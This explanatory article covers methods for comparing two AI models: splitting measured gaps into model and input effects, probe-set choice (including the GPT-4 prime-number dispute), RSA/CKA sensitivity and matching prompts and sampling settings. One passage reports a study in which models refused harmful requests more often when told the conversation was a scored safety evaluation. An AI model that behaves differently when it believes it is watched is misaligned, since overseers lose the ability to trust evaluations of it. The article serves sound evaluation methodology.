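# Separating input mismatch from real differences when comparing two AI models

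## What a measured difference between two models consists of

Comparing two AI models means running both on some inputs, measuring something about each, and looking at the difference. Companies do this to decide whether a new version answers better than the old one, researchers to find out what a round of training changed, and auditors to catch unintended behaviour. The measured difference depends on the models, the inputs each one received, and how the measurement works, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the inputs for a fact about the models.

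Most of this work concerns language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's main AI assistants, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. A prompt of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore produces 6,400 activations, each with perhaps a few thousand entries. Each layer's attention mechanism moves information between token positions, so an activation depends on the preceding text as well as on the token. For example, the activation for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings".

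Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Further training on a smaller, more specific dataset turns a base model into a fine-tuned model, such as a chat assistant. The two models usually share an architecture, so their activations have the same length and can be subtracted from each other. The result may still mislead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that the internal coordinates can shift during training, so a concept found at one checkpoint does not automatically have a counterpart at another.

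### Behaviour, similarity scores and model diffing

A comparison of behaviour uses only the models' outputs, such as how often each model answers correctly, how often it refuses, and how users rate it. The inputs used for the comparison are called the probe set. Outputs are fairly easy to compare because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which model produced it. The weakness is coverage, since standard evaluations test only the abilities and tendencies their designers had in mind, and so miss unexpected shifts between one revision of a model and the next (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*).

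Similarity scores compare the internal activations of two models. Individual neurons usually can't be matched directly, because they come in no common order and the models may have different numbers of them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compare the relations between inputs within each model. A researcher runs the same inputs, say 1,000 of them, through both models and records, for each model, how similar the activations at some layer are for every pair of inputs. The score measures how well the two tables of pairwise similarities agree. If both models place a question about tax close to a question about contracts and far from a recipe, the score rises, even if no neuron in one model resembles any neuron in the other. The result is a single number that measures how similar the representations are but not in what ways.

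Model diffing is the attempt to find what a difference between two models consists of. *Diff Mining* (2026) defines it as the study of how a model's representations and internal circuitry change over fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues apply the term to any two models, and count as a difference both a feature that only one model has and a shared feature that the two use differently. Kempf and colleagues extend it to methods in which a language model describes how two sets of outputs differ. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder might turn an activation of 4,000 numbers into a list of 32,000, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by that entry's direction and adds up the results, which should rebuild the original activation. Training penalises both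 bad reconstruction and the use of many entries at once. Each entry is called a latent and ideally stands for one concept. To identify that concept, researchers collect the inputs on which the latent is strongest and look for a common theme.

To diff two models this way, researchers run both on the same prompts and check which latents have become more or less active. A crosscoder is a variant that learns from two models at once and gives each latent one direction per model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) train theirs on pairs of activations from matched inputs. A latent that seems to belong to only one model may represent something fine-tuning introduced, but Barez and colleagues advise treating this as a hypothesis until further tests confirm it.

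None of these comparisons can replace another. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) reason in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two models differ in their outputs, they must also differ internally at some layer, unless the final layer explains the whole difference. But two models can agree in their outputs and compute them in dissimilar ways. The agreement may also come from the probe set, since two classifiers can agree on easy inputs but disagree on unusual ones.

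### Splitting the gap

Write $g(f, x)$ for the quantity measured when model $f$ runs on input $x$. It could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the strength of some latent. Let $P_A$ be the mix of inputs that model A received and $P_B$ the mix that model B received, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for an average over a mix. The raw gap is B's average on B's inputs minus A's average on A's inputs. Adding and subtracting one further quantity, the average of model B on A's inputs, splits it in two:

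$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_B}[g(f_B,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{P_A}[g(f_A,x)]}_{\text{raw gap}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_A}[g(f_B,x)-g(f_A,x)]}_{\text{model effect on A's inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_B}[g(f_B,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{P_A}[g(f_B,x)]}_{\text{input effect under model B}}$$

The model effect is the difference between two models given the same inputs. The input effect is the difference that comes from changing the inputs while keeping the model fixed. For any quantity that can be averaged over inputs, the measured difference is exactly the sum of these two effects. RSA and CKA scores are not such quantities because they depend on pairs of inputs, so they need a separate correction for the influence of the inputs.

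Suppose a company runs two models. Model A answers 90% of easy prompts and 50% of hard prompts correctly, and model B answers 92% and 54%. Easy prompts make up 80% of what users send to A and 40% of what they send to B.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | On A's traffic (80% easy) | On B's traffic (40% easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 82.0 | 66.0 |
| Model B | 92 | 54 | 84.4 | 69.2 |

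In the company's logs, A scores 82.0 and B scores 69.2. B looks 12.8 points worse, although it is better on both types of prompt. The model effect on A's traffic is 84.4 − 82.0 = +2.4, and the input effect under B is 69.2 − 84.4 = −15.2. The two effects add up to −12.8.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper, though *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) traces similar observations to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, show that Simpson's own point was that the same table can call for either an overall comparison or a comparison within types, depending on what causes what. A comparison should hold fixed something that affects the outcome and that the model did not cause, but not a consequence of the model. Logged traffic can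 contain both. If A's poor first answers lead to difficult follow-up questions, a comparison that holds difficulty fixed removes part of A's real fault from the measured difference.

The split comes from demography. Keiding and Clayton trace the idea to January 1844, when the actuary Neison objected to comparing the average age at death in districts whose populations differed in age. He proposed recalculating each district's figure as if its population had the age distribution of the metropolis. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa turned this into a way to split the gap between two death rates into one part due to differences in death rates at each age and another due to differences in age structure. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version for wage gaps in 1973, hence the names Kitagawa decomposition and Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. For AI models, prompt type replaces age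 and error rate replaces mortality. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies the idea to a single machine-learning model that does worse in a new setting, and compares its performance on a distribution of inputs that both settings cover.

Someone with access to both models and to A's prompts can measure the missing average by running B on those prompts. Demographers such as Kitagawa have to estimate it, because nobody can give one district's population to another district and count the deaths.

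Without the prompts, the analyst has to compare the models by prompt type, and the result can depend heavily on how fine the types are. Keiding and Clayton reprint a table from 1882 in which the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard compared the deaths of medical doctors with those of other men. There were 341 deaths among the doctors. Death rates by age for the whole country gave an expected number of 301, which makes medicine look unhealthy. Separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside gave 392, which makes it look healthy. Labels such as "easy" and "hard" carry the same risk. If B's hard prompts are harder than A's, the difference in difficulty is wrongly counted as part of the model effect.

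### Why the split has two answers

We could equally well hold B's traffic fixed. The model effect is then 69.2 − 66.0 = +3.2, and the input effect under model A is 66.0 − 82.0 = −16.0. The sum is again −12.8.

The two answers differ because B's advantage over A is 2 points on easy prompts and 4 on hard ones. Weighted by A's traffic, which is 80% easy and 20% hard, the average advantage is 2.4 points. Weighted by B's traffic, which is 40% easy and 60% hard, it is 3.2. The input effect also depends on which model is used to measure it. Moving 40% of the traffic from easy to hard prompts lowers A's score by 40% of its 40-point drop between the two types, or 16.0 points. It lowers B's score by 40% of a 38-point drop, or 15.2. The two splits would agree if B's advantage were the same on both types.

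The 0.8-point difference between them is the interaction between model and data. An analyst can report it separately or split it between the two components. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies Kitagawa's method to the labour market, does both. Splitting it equally is the same as using the average of the two mixes, as Kitagawa did, and gives +2.8 and −15.6 here.

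The choice hardly matters in this example because B scores higher on either mix. But if B scored 46% on hard prompts instead of 54%, the model effect would be +0.8 on A's traffic and −1.6 on B's, and both figures would be correct.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in hospital data. For each of 139 subsets of a set of intensive-care patients, they split the gap in death rates between men and women into two components, once with each sex as the reference. At least one component changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level, so many may be noise. Still, they also prove that reversals can occur with unlimited data and a correct model, and they recommend that analysts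 always report both directions. They distrust averages of the two directions with good reason, since averaging hides any difference in sign.

That advice also applies to AI models, except when the decision being made determines which mix of prompts to use. A company deciding whether to move model A's users to model B should compare both models on A's traffic, because those are the prompts B would get. A researcher who wants to describe the two models in general has no such reason to choose one mix, and does better to publish the results by prompt type.

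Analysts often want to know which input features lie behind a model effect, and they use standard tools that break a function into one piece per feature. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows that two popular tools of this kind can attribute differences to the function even when it is identical in both groups. In the paper's simplest case, the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ in both groups, and only the average of $x_1$ differs. One tool centres each piece on the group it came from, so the piece for $x_1$ differs between the groups, and a change in the constant term cancels out that difference. Applied to two copies of the same model on different traffic, such a tool would report differences between the copies.

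### Three problems that need different remedies

An input effect in the strict sense arises only when the models received different inputs. Usage data are the standard example. *LLMartini* (2025) describes an interface for sending a request to several language models. Users called on all four available models in 58.5% of requests, and in the rest they chose which models got which task. It therefore made sense to normalise the like and dislike rates within each type of task before comparing models, as the researchers did. Where possible, it is better to use a paired comparison, which sends every input to both models and takes the difference for each input. Mismatched inputs also occur in studies of model internals, for instance when a chat model's prompts are wrapped in a chat template, the special tokens that mark whose turn it is, while the base model gets bare text.

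Pairing brings the input effect to zero, but the probe set can still favor one model. In the altered traffic example, B gains on easy prompts and loses on hard ones, so the chosen share of easy prompts determines which model wins, even when the inputs are perfectly matched.

The wording of a prompt can skew a comparison just as much. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares vision-language models with children on cognitive tasks, a system prompt that cast the model as an expert raised InternVL 8B's accuracy on matrix reasoning by 12.7 points and lowered the smaller InternVL 2B's by 20.3 points. The gap between the two models moved by 33 points, although both received the same text. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports a similar split on summarisation, where changes to word forms in the prompt raised Command R+'s performance by 23.6%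 and lowered that of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B by about 16% each. These effects look large for such small changes, and they probably come from the more sensitive cases the researchers tried. Even so, they show that giving every model the same prompt can favour one model over another.

A lopsided probe set can also hide a difference. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) compared language models before and after training against one kind of bias, to see whether other kinds got worse. Averaged over all contexts, they had not, but in ambiguous contexts alone the models had become clearly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Adding more inputs of the same sort makes the lopsided result more precise without correcting it. The remedy is to choose the probe set to suit the question and to report results by input type.

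Even with a well-chosen, fully paired probe set, a measured difference can also come from unequal scales. Suppose fine-tuning multiplied every activation by 1.5 and changed nothing else. As Klabunde and colleagues explain, the angles between activations would stay the same, but all distances would grow by a factor of 1.5. A comparison based on distances would then report a change everywhere. Latents can exaggerate the effect, because many sparse autoencoders set a latent to zero unless its strength passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0, a latent with a strength of 0.8 in the base model counts as zero, but its strength of 1.2 in the fine-tuned model counts in full, so a uniform change in scale looks like a new feature.

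Differences between models on behavioural tests can also depend on the test method. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested whether models handle sentences with words such as "only" and "too". One method compared the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences, and every model did better than chance. Other methods used prompts to question the models, and the smaller models did worse than the larger ones. Judging a sentence on request is harder than assigning it a probability, so a gap between a small and a large model on the prompted test partly reflects their ability to answer that kind of question, not only how well they understand the sentences.

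Rescaling the measurements or using a measure that ignores scale corrects for unequal scales, but it also has a drawback. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure cannot distinguish any two representations that differ only in a way it ignores. If the larger activations in the fine-tuned model do affect its outputs, a score that ignores size will not capture that difference.

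## Choosing the inputs on which two models are compared

Even when two models receive the same inputs, an unbalanced set of test inputs can by itself produce a very large difference between them. The best-known case is from 2023, when many users suspected that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, was getting worse.

### The GPT-4 prime-number test

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. For the first version of the paper, they gave both models the same 500 numbers and asked whether each was prime. The March model was correct on 97.6% of them and the June model on 2.4%.

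All 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a set, and one that always answers "composite" (not prime) scores 0%, even if neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that most of the drop came from a change in which answer the model usually gave. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. GPT-3.5, an older model, had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that the models' default guess had changed and that all four versions were about equally bad at the task.

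For a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites drawn at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000. On the enlarged set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's drop was therefore 32.9 points, about a third of the original 95.2. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which is consistent with the objection. But the March version probably didn't call nearly everything prime, since its accuracy would then have been about 50% rather than 84.0%.

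The results probably differ because the two teams used very different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. If the March model still recognised 97.6% of the primes, its overall score of 84.0% means it got 70.4% of the composites right, barely more than the share ending in those digits. Chen and colleagues also mention that the model handled numbers divisible by 2 or 5 correctly, and they quote a response that wrongly says 4,323 is not divisible by 3. The March model may therefore have caught the obvious composites and called almost everything else prime. This would fit both sets of results, though neither team tested it directly.

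The same figures can be reweighted to other mixes of numbers. The June model got 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites right. With the estimate of 70.4% for the March model on composites, the scores would be:

| Share of primes in the probe set | March GPT-4 | June GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (first version of the paper) | 97.6 | 2.4 | −95.2 |
| 50% (later version) | 84.0 | 51.1 | −32.9 |
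| 11% (all whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000) | 73.4 | 89.1 | +15.7 |

A random sample of whole numbers would be the most natural choice here, but it would give the most misleading comparison, because the June model would have looked much better than the March model while giving practically the same answer every time. On the evenly split set, any constant answer scores 50%, so the drop from 84.0% to 51.1% reflects a lost ability to tell primes from composites, or at least from easy composites.

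Most of that loss comes from the June model not writing out its reasoning. The prompts asked for step-by-step thinking, but the average response fell from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June, just enough for a bare answer. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test without asking for steps, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Asking for steps therefore added 24.4 points in March and 0.1 in June. Without that request, the drop between versions is 8.6 points instead of 32.9, so about three quarters of it depends on whether the model wrote out its steps. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the reasons for the change were not clear.

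Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the missing steps but thought they made little difference, because the March model listed the divisors to check and then merely asserted that none of them worked. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March model's responses, found the logic mostly sound, and counted seven correct conclusions. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a first written step such as "check whether the number is even" is enough to catch more than half of all composites in the range, even if the model doesn't carry out any of the later checks. On this evidence, the June model differed mainly in that it no longer reliably followed the instruction. Users who relied on it to do so would still have received worse answers.

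Default answers also appear in newer and much larger comparisons. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 1,348 language models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 questions with the answer "yes" and 128 with the answer "no". BgGPT got every "yes" question right and every "no" question wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse, so their overall scores were nearly identical, at 48.8% and 51.2%. On a set with only "yes" questions, they would have scored 100% and 0%, like the two versions of GPT-4. A third model, calme, got over 90% of each kind right. The overall score on the balanced set distinguishes calme from the other two, but telling BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma apart requires scoring the "yes" and "no" questions separately.

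Balancing the correct answers in the set beforehand is safer than removing each model's preference statistically afterward. Luo and colleagues tried the statistical approach. They estimated how much better or worse each model does on questions with a given correct answer, then left that part out of its score. Two models that differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761 moved in opposite directions, one from rank 396 to 814 and the other from 344 to 97. It isn't clear that the new ranks are better. After a similar adjustment in a separate experiment with 17 models, the ranking's correlation with one from a scoring method that ignores answer labels fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Questions with different correct answers can also differ in content, so the adjustment may remove some real ability along with the preference.

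### Which categories go into a similarity score

Someone reading a list of 500 primes can notice that the answer is always "yes". Similarity scores such as RSA and CKA offer no such clue, because usually nobody knows how similar two models ought to be. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) avoids this problem by using vowels. Each vowel has characteristic resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, and the frequencies of the two lowest give its position on a two-dimensional map. Standard signal processing recovers this map from recordings without using any of the models being compared, so the map can serve as an external reference.

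For each model, they averaged the activations for every vowel category and measured the distance between each pair of categories. They then checked whether ranking the pairs by distance gave the same order as on the acoustic map. This is RSA with the acoustics in place of the second model. They tested 15 languages and 27 representations, including trained speech models, audio compression models, simple spectral features computed without learning, and untrained networks. The median score was 0.90 for the trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for the spectral features and 0.50 for the untrained networks. Training thus seems to give an advantage of about 0.05 over simple signal processing.

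How far does that advantage depend on the choice of vowels? The English data distinguish 28 vowel categories. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets at each of several sizes and recalculated the gap between one speech model and one set of spectral features:

| Number of categories | Average gap | Standard deviation between subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
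| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | (only one set) |

If two analysts each chose five vowels at random, the gaps they reported would differ by 0.146 on average, while the effect they are trying to measure is 0.0545. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the spectral features would even come out ahead in about a third of the five-vowel subsets.

The average gap stays almost constant as the number of categories changes, but the spread between subsets falls by a factor of six between 5 and 20 categories. Khaous and Wisniewski's conclusion that the number of categories has no measurable effect is therefore true of the average gap but not of the spread, and an analyst who has only one set is much better off with a large one. Part of the fall in spread is automatic, because any two subsets of 20 out of 28 categories share at least 12.

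Random subsets may be more unusual than any a researcher would choose. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only subsets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages, the standard deviation at five categories fell to 0.113, still twice the effect. They also tried to predict the gap from four statistics that describe how well a subset covers the vowel map, but these explained only about a tenth of the variance. A reader therefore cannot infer the gap from a description such as "five well-spread vowels".

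An analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the inputs. For example, a researcher who averages prompts by topic must decide whether tax law and contract law count as one topic or two. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised every score, by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest representations but only 0.03 for the six strongest. This shrank the lead of a strong speech model over untrained networks of the same design from 0.317 to 0.224. Weak models presumably gain more from coarse categories because they no longer have to get the fine distinctions right.

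Researchers also commonly discard very short vowel sounds, because their formants are hard to measure. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features were ahead, raising the minimum duration from 0 to 100 milliseconds moved the gap from −0.047 to −0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski proposed a simple check to predict when such a filter would distort the comparison, which was to compare the mix of vowels among the discarded sounds with the mix among those kept. Before running the analysis, they registered the prediction that a larger mismatch would mean a larger effect on the comparison between models. Across the 15 languages, the correlation was only 0.12, indistinguishable from zero. Russian lost the most sounds and had the most biased filter, but ranked only fourth in the size of the effect. The only reliable check was to repeat the comparison with several thresholds.

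Rankings of models were more stable than the sizes of the gaps between them. Between two random draws of 14 English categories, the rankings of all 27 representations correlated at 0.93. Excluding the untrained networks and a vision model included as a control, which are easy to rank last, lowered the correlation to 0.84. With five categories, it fell to 0.31. This matters because the data contain only five vowel categories for Spanish, seven for Mandarin and eight for Polish. Rankings of languages by how well models represent them were less stable, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.79 when the minimum duration or the distance formula changed.

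The paper's subtitle, *What You Compare Beats How You Compare It*, is therefore only partly right. The choice of categories affects the size of a gap more than the choice of similarity measure does. For rankings, the choice of categories matters more only when there are few of them. In English, the rankings of the same 16 representations by RSA and by Procrustes, another common measure, had a correlation of 0.64, lower than the 0.84 between rankings from two draws of 14 categories.

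The evidence is also narrow. The sample has 15 languages, but the results on subsets and merging come from English alone, the only one with enough categories. The duration test covered 8 of the 27 representations, and its average effect across languages could be zero. In most comparisons of language models, each row of the similarity table is a single prompt, so researchers have to choose which prompts to include but not how to group them. The sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to other kinds of data. But RSA and CKA start from a table of pairwise similarities whatever the data, so neither measure can make up for a poor choice of what goes into the table.

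### Similarity from one dataset to another

Comparisons of image models show how much the choice of a whole dataset matters. Ciernik and colleagues ran 64 vision models on 23 image datasets (*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, 2025). They calculated CKA scores for all of the roughly 2,000 pairs of models on each dataset, then correlated the scores between datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs that are relatively similar on flower photographs, for example, are also relatively similar on medical scans.

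The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. This is fairly strong, but squaring it shows that one dataset's scores typically account for only a little over half of the variation in another's. The correlation is also unaffected by any overall shift in scores, so even if it were perfect, two models with a CKA of 0.6 on one dataset could have 0.8 on another.

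How the models had learned affected consistency most. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities. Similarities were least consistent between supervised models, which learn to sort images into labelled categories, and image-text models, which learn to match images with captions. Model size mattered less, and architecture hardly mattered. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so those features work poorly on images outside the categories. Another explanation they offer is that they took the self-supervised activations from a layer that may lie further from the model's final task.

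The effects of the training objective and the training data are hard to separate. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled dataset, was supervised. Differences in training data could therefore partly explain the ranking of objectives.

The choice of dataset matters most for pairs of models that are moderately similar. For pairs that were very similar or very dissimilar on average, measured similarity varied little between datasets. Similarities measured on medical images or aircraft photographs agreed poorly with those measured on nearly every other dataset. Even results on the standard ImageNet-1k agreed rather poorly with those on two popular small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

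These results bear on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that as AI models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. Ciernik and colleagues found that two models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations on datasets from a single domain, such as flowers. On ImageNet-1k the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. So support for the hypothesis can depend on which dataset a researcher uses.

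*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) calculates CKA for 23 language models separately on general text, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about truthfulness. On the general text, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest score of any pair, 0.106, although models from the same family usually had higher scores. Researchers should check a surprising result like this on other inputs before treating it as a fact about the models.

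### Inputs that are trivial or impossible for every model

A probe set can also be so easy or so hard that it barely separates the models. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) looked for images that were too easy or too hard in the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. They chose 11 models that differed as much as possible in design and training. For 46.0% of the images, at least 10 of the models were correct, and for another 11.5%, at least 10 were wrong. Nearly all the differences between the models therefore came from the remaining 42.5%.

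In a more controlled experiment, they trained variants of one network, changing a single factor at a time. They measured error consistency, which is 1 if two models fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. It was around 0.7 whatever they changed, and a different architecture made no more difference than random variation in the hardware. But when they removed the trivial and impossible images from the test set, error consistency fell sharply, often nearly to zero.

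Meding and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned quite different things and that the dataset had hidden the difference. They argue that the fall in agreement isn't automatic, because two models could still agree on every remaining image. That is true, but the selection still biases the result towards lower agreement. With only two models, removing every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements. With 11 or 13 models the bias is weaker but still present. The experiment shows that the trivial and impossible images produced much of the agreement, but the values near zero probably exaggerate how independent the models are.

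Language benchmarks have the same problem to very different degrees. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested 12 language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All the models got the same result on 148 questions (36.5%), so those questions separated no pair of models. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, 40 of the 871 questions (less than 5%) were answered correctly by every model. Such percentages depend on the models tested as well as the questions, because adding one weak model to a group of strong ones can make many trivial questions informative.

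Questions with identical results do not change which of two models scores higher. If a share $u$ of the inputs gives the same result for every model, the gap on the whole set is

$$D_{\text{all}} = (1-u)\,D_{\text{rest}},$$

where $D_{\text{rest}}$ is the gap on the remaining inputs. With Pall's 36.5%, a gap of 1 point on the full benchmark is a gap of about 1.6 points on the questions that separate at least one pair of models. Removing the others makes the difference look bigger but adds no evidence. The real cost is that a benchmark of 406 questions does the work of one with 258.

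Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational testing, puts a number on how informative a question is. Suppose a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The information that the answer provides about the model's ability is $a^2p(1-p)$. It is greatest when $p$ is one half. A question that the model has a 95% chance of getting right provides only about a fifth as much. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) relies on this result to pick questions whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated ability. It follows that no fixed set is equally informative about a weak model and a strong one. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) makes the related point that even flawless questions can separate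 models poorly if their difficulty doesn't suit the models under test.

As models improve, a benchmark can stop distinguishing between them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that the toxicity benchmark RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023, but researchers kept using it beyond 2024. A finding of "no difference" on such a benchmark is very weak evidence that the models are alike.

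### Representative, balanced and discriminating sets

The right probe set depends on what the comparison is for. A representative set copies the mix of inputs in a particular use, such as a company's own traffic, and is the right choice for predicting how the models will perform there. The result holds only for that use, and many of the inputs may be easy for both models, so detecting a small difference can take a lot of data. A model that always gives the most common answer can also score well on a representative set, as the June GPT-4 would have on a random sample of whole numbers.

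A balanced set contains equal numbers of each correct answer, or of each type of input. It is better for finding out whether a model can tell two things apart, because a model gains nothing by always giving the same answer. Its overall average usually doesn't reflect performance in real use, but anyone who knows the actual mix of inputs can reweight the results by type, as in the table of prime shares above. Balancing one property does not balance the others. Chen and colleagues' later set was balanced between primes and composites, but most of its composites were easy, and Narayanan and Kapoor reached a different view of the March model using a set of hard composites. No set can balance every property, so the ones to balance are those that could make the models' results differ even if the models were equal in the ability being tested. For yes-or-no questions, the correct answer is nearly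 always one of these properties.

A discriminating set concentrates on inputs where the models are likely to differ. This is the most efficient way to find out whether two models differ at all, or which of several models best fits some data. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), which compares models of how people judge faces, tests the second use in simulation. The researchers generated judgements from one model, added noise, and checked whether they could identify that model from the results. They identified it more often with sets of faces chosen to make the models disagree than with random sets. But the size of a difference on a discriminating set can't be used to estimate its size in ordinary use, because the selection inflates it.

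Discriminating sets can also bias the comparison. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their errors independently. If the analyst keeps only the questions that model A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 70%, although they are equally good. The analyst has to select questions in a way that treats both models alike, preferably without using their results at all. Other models' results or human judgement can be used instead. In an experiment by Meding and colleagues, people who saw one trivial and one impossible image picked the one that was easier for the networks 81% of the time. An analyst could therefore screen out many uninformative inputs before running either model.

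Whichever kind of set the analyst chooses, readers need to know enough about it to tell whether another reasonable choice would have changed the answer. The evidence above suggests reporting:

- The inputs themselves, or at least every category and its size. Khaous and Wisniewski found no summary that could stand in for the list. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for publishing each model's response to each question, and describes an archive that already holds over 10 million such responses.
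- Any rule for leaving inputs out, with the results under a few different versions of the rule.
- Scores broken down by correct answer and input type, next to the score that a constant answer would earn. Had the first GPT-4 paper included the second figure, readers would have seen at once that always answering "prime" scores 100%.
- The number of inputs on which the two models' results differ. This also determines how much a paired significance test can detect.
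- For RSA and CKA, the scores on at least one other dataset of a different kind, especially if the first score is in the middle of the range. Corrections to the scores themselves can remove some distortions, but they can't supply inputs that the set never contained.

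## Giving both models the same prompts and testing the paired differences

A paired comparison removes the effect of the input only if both models receive the same input. That input includes the user's text and any instructions and formatting that developers add without the user seeing them. The settings that control how the software turns each model's probabilities into text, and when the answer has to stop, must also match. A mismatch in any of these can look like a difference between the models.

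### What "the same prompt" includes

Developers usually place a system prompt, a block of instructions, before the conversation, and even a short instruction can change a model's behavior a lot. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) sent four models the same 199 harmful requests in six languages and varied only a note in front of each request. A note saying the conversation was a scored safety evaluation raised refusals by 13.8 percentage points on average. If only one of two models had received that note, it would have looked far more cautious than the other.

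Giving the note to both models can still change the gap between them. Gemma 3 27B refused more than 91% of the harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada without the note, so its refusal rate had little room to rise. The note would bring a less cautious model's rate closer to Gemma's.

Models from different families have different chat templates, so the closest match is the same conversation formatted with each model's own template. To compare a base model with its fine-tuned chat version, a researcher can give both models bare text, which is unfamiliar to the chat model, or give both the chat template, which is unfamiliar to the base model. Either choice keeps the inputs identical, and trying both shows whether the result depends on the format. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the researcher supplies none. Printing each model's complete input, including special tokens, reveals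 these additions.

Providers have different default sampling settings, so a researcher who leaves them alone may be comparing one model's most typical answers with another model's more random ones. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling settings control how the software picks one. A low temperature favours the likeliest tokens. A top-p of 0.95 restricts the choice to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

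A limit on the length of answers can hide a difference between models. Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and allowed each answer up to 1,024 tokens. The original model's answers averaged 496 tokens and the fine-tuned model's averaged 68. A limit of 100 tokens would probably have cut off most of the original model's answers and hidden much of the difference in length. The same limit can also leave one model less space to answer than another, because models divide text into tokens differently and some write out long reasoning first.

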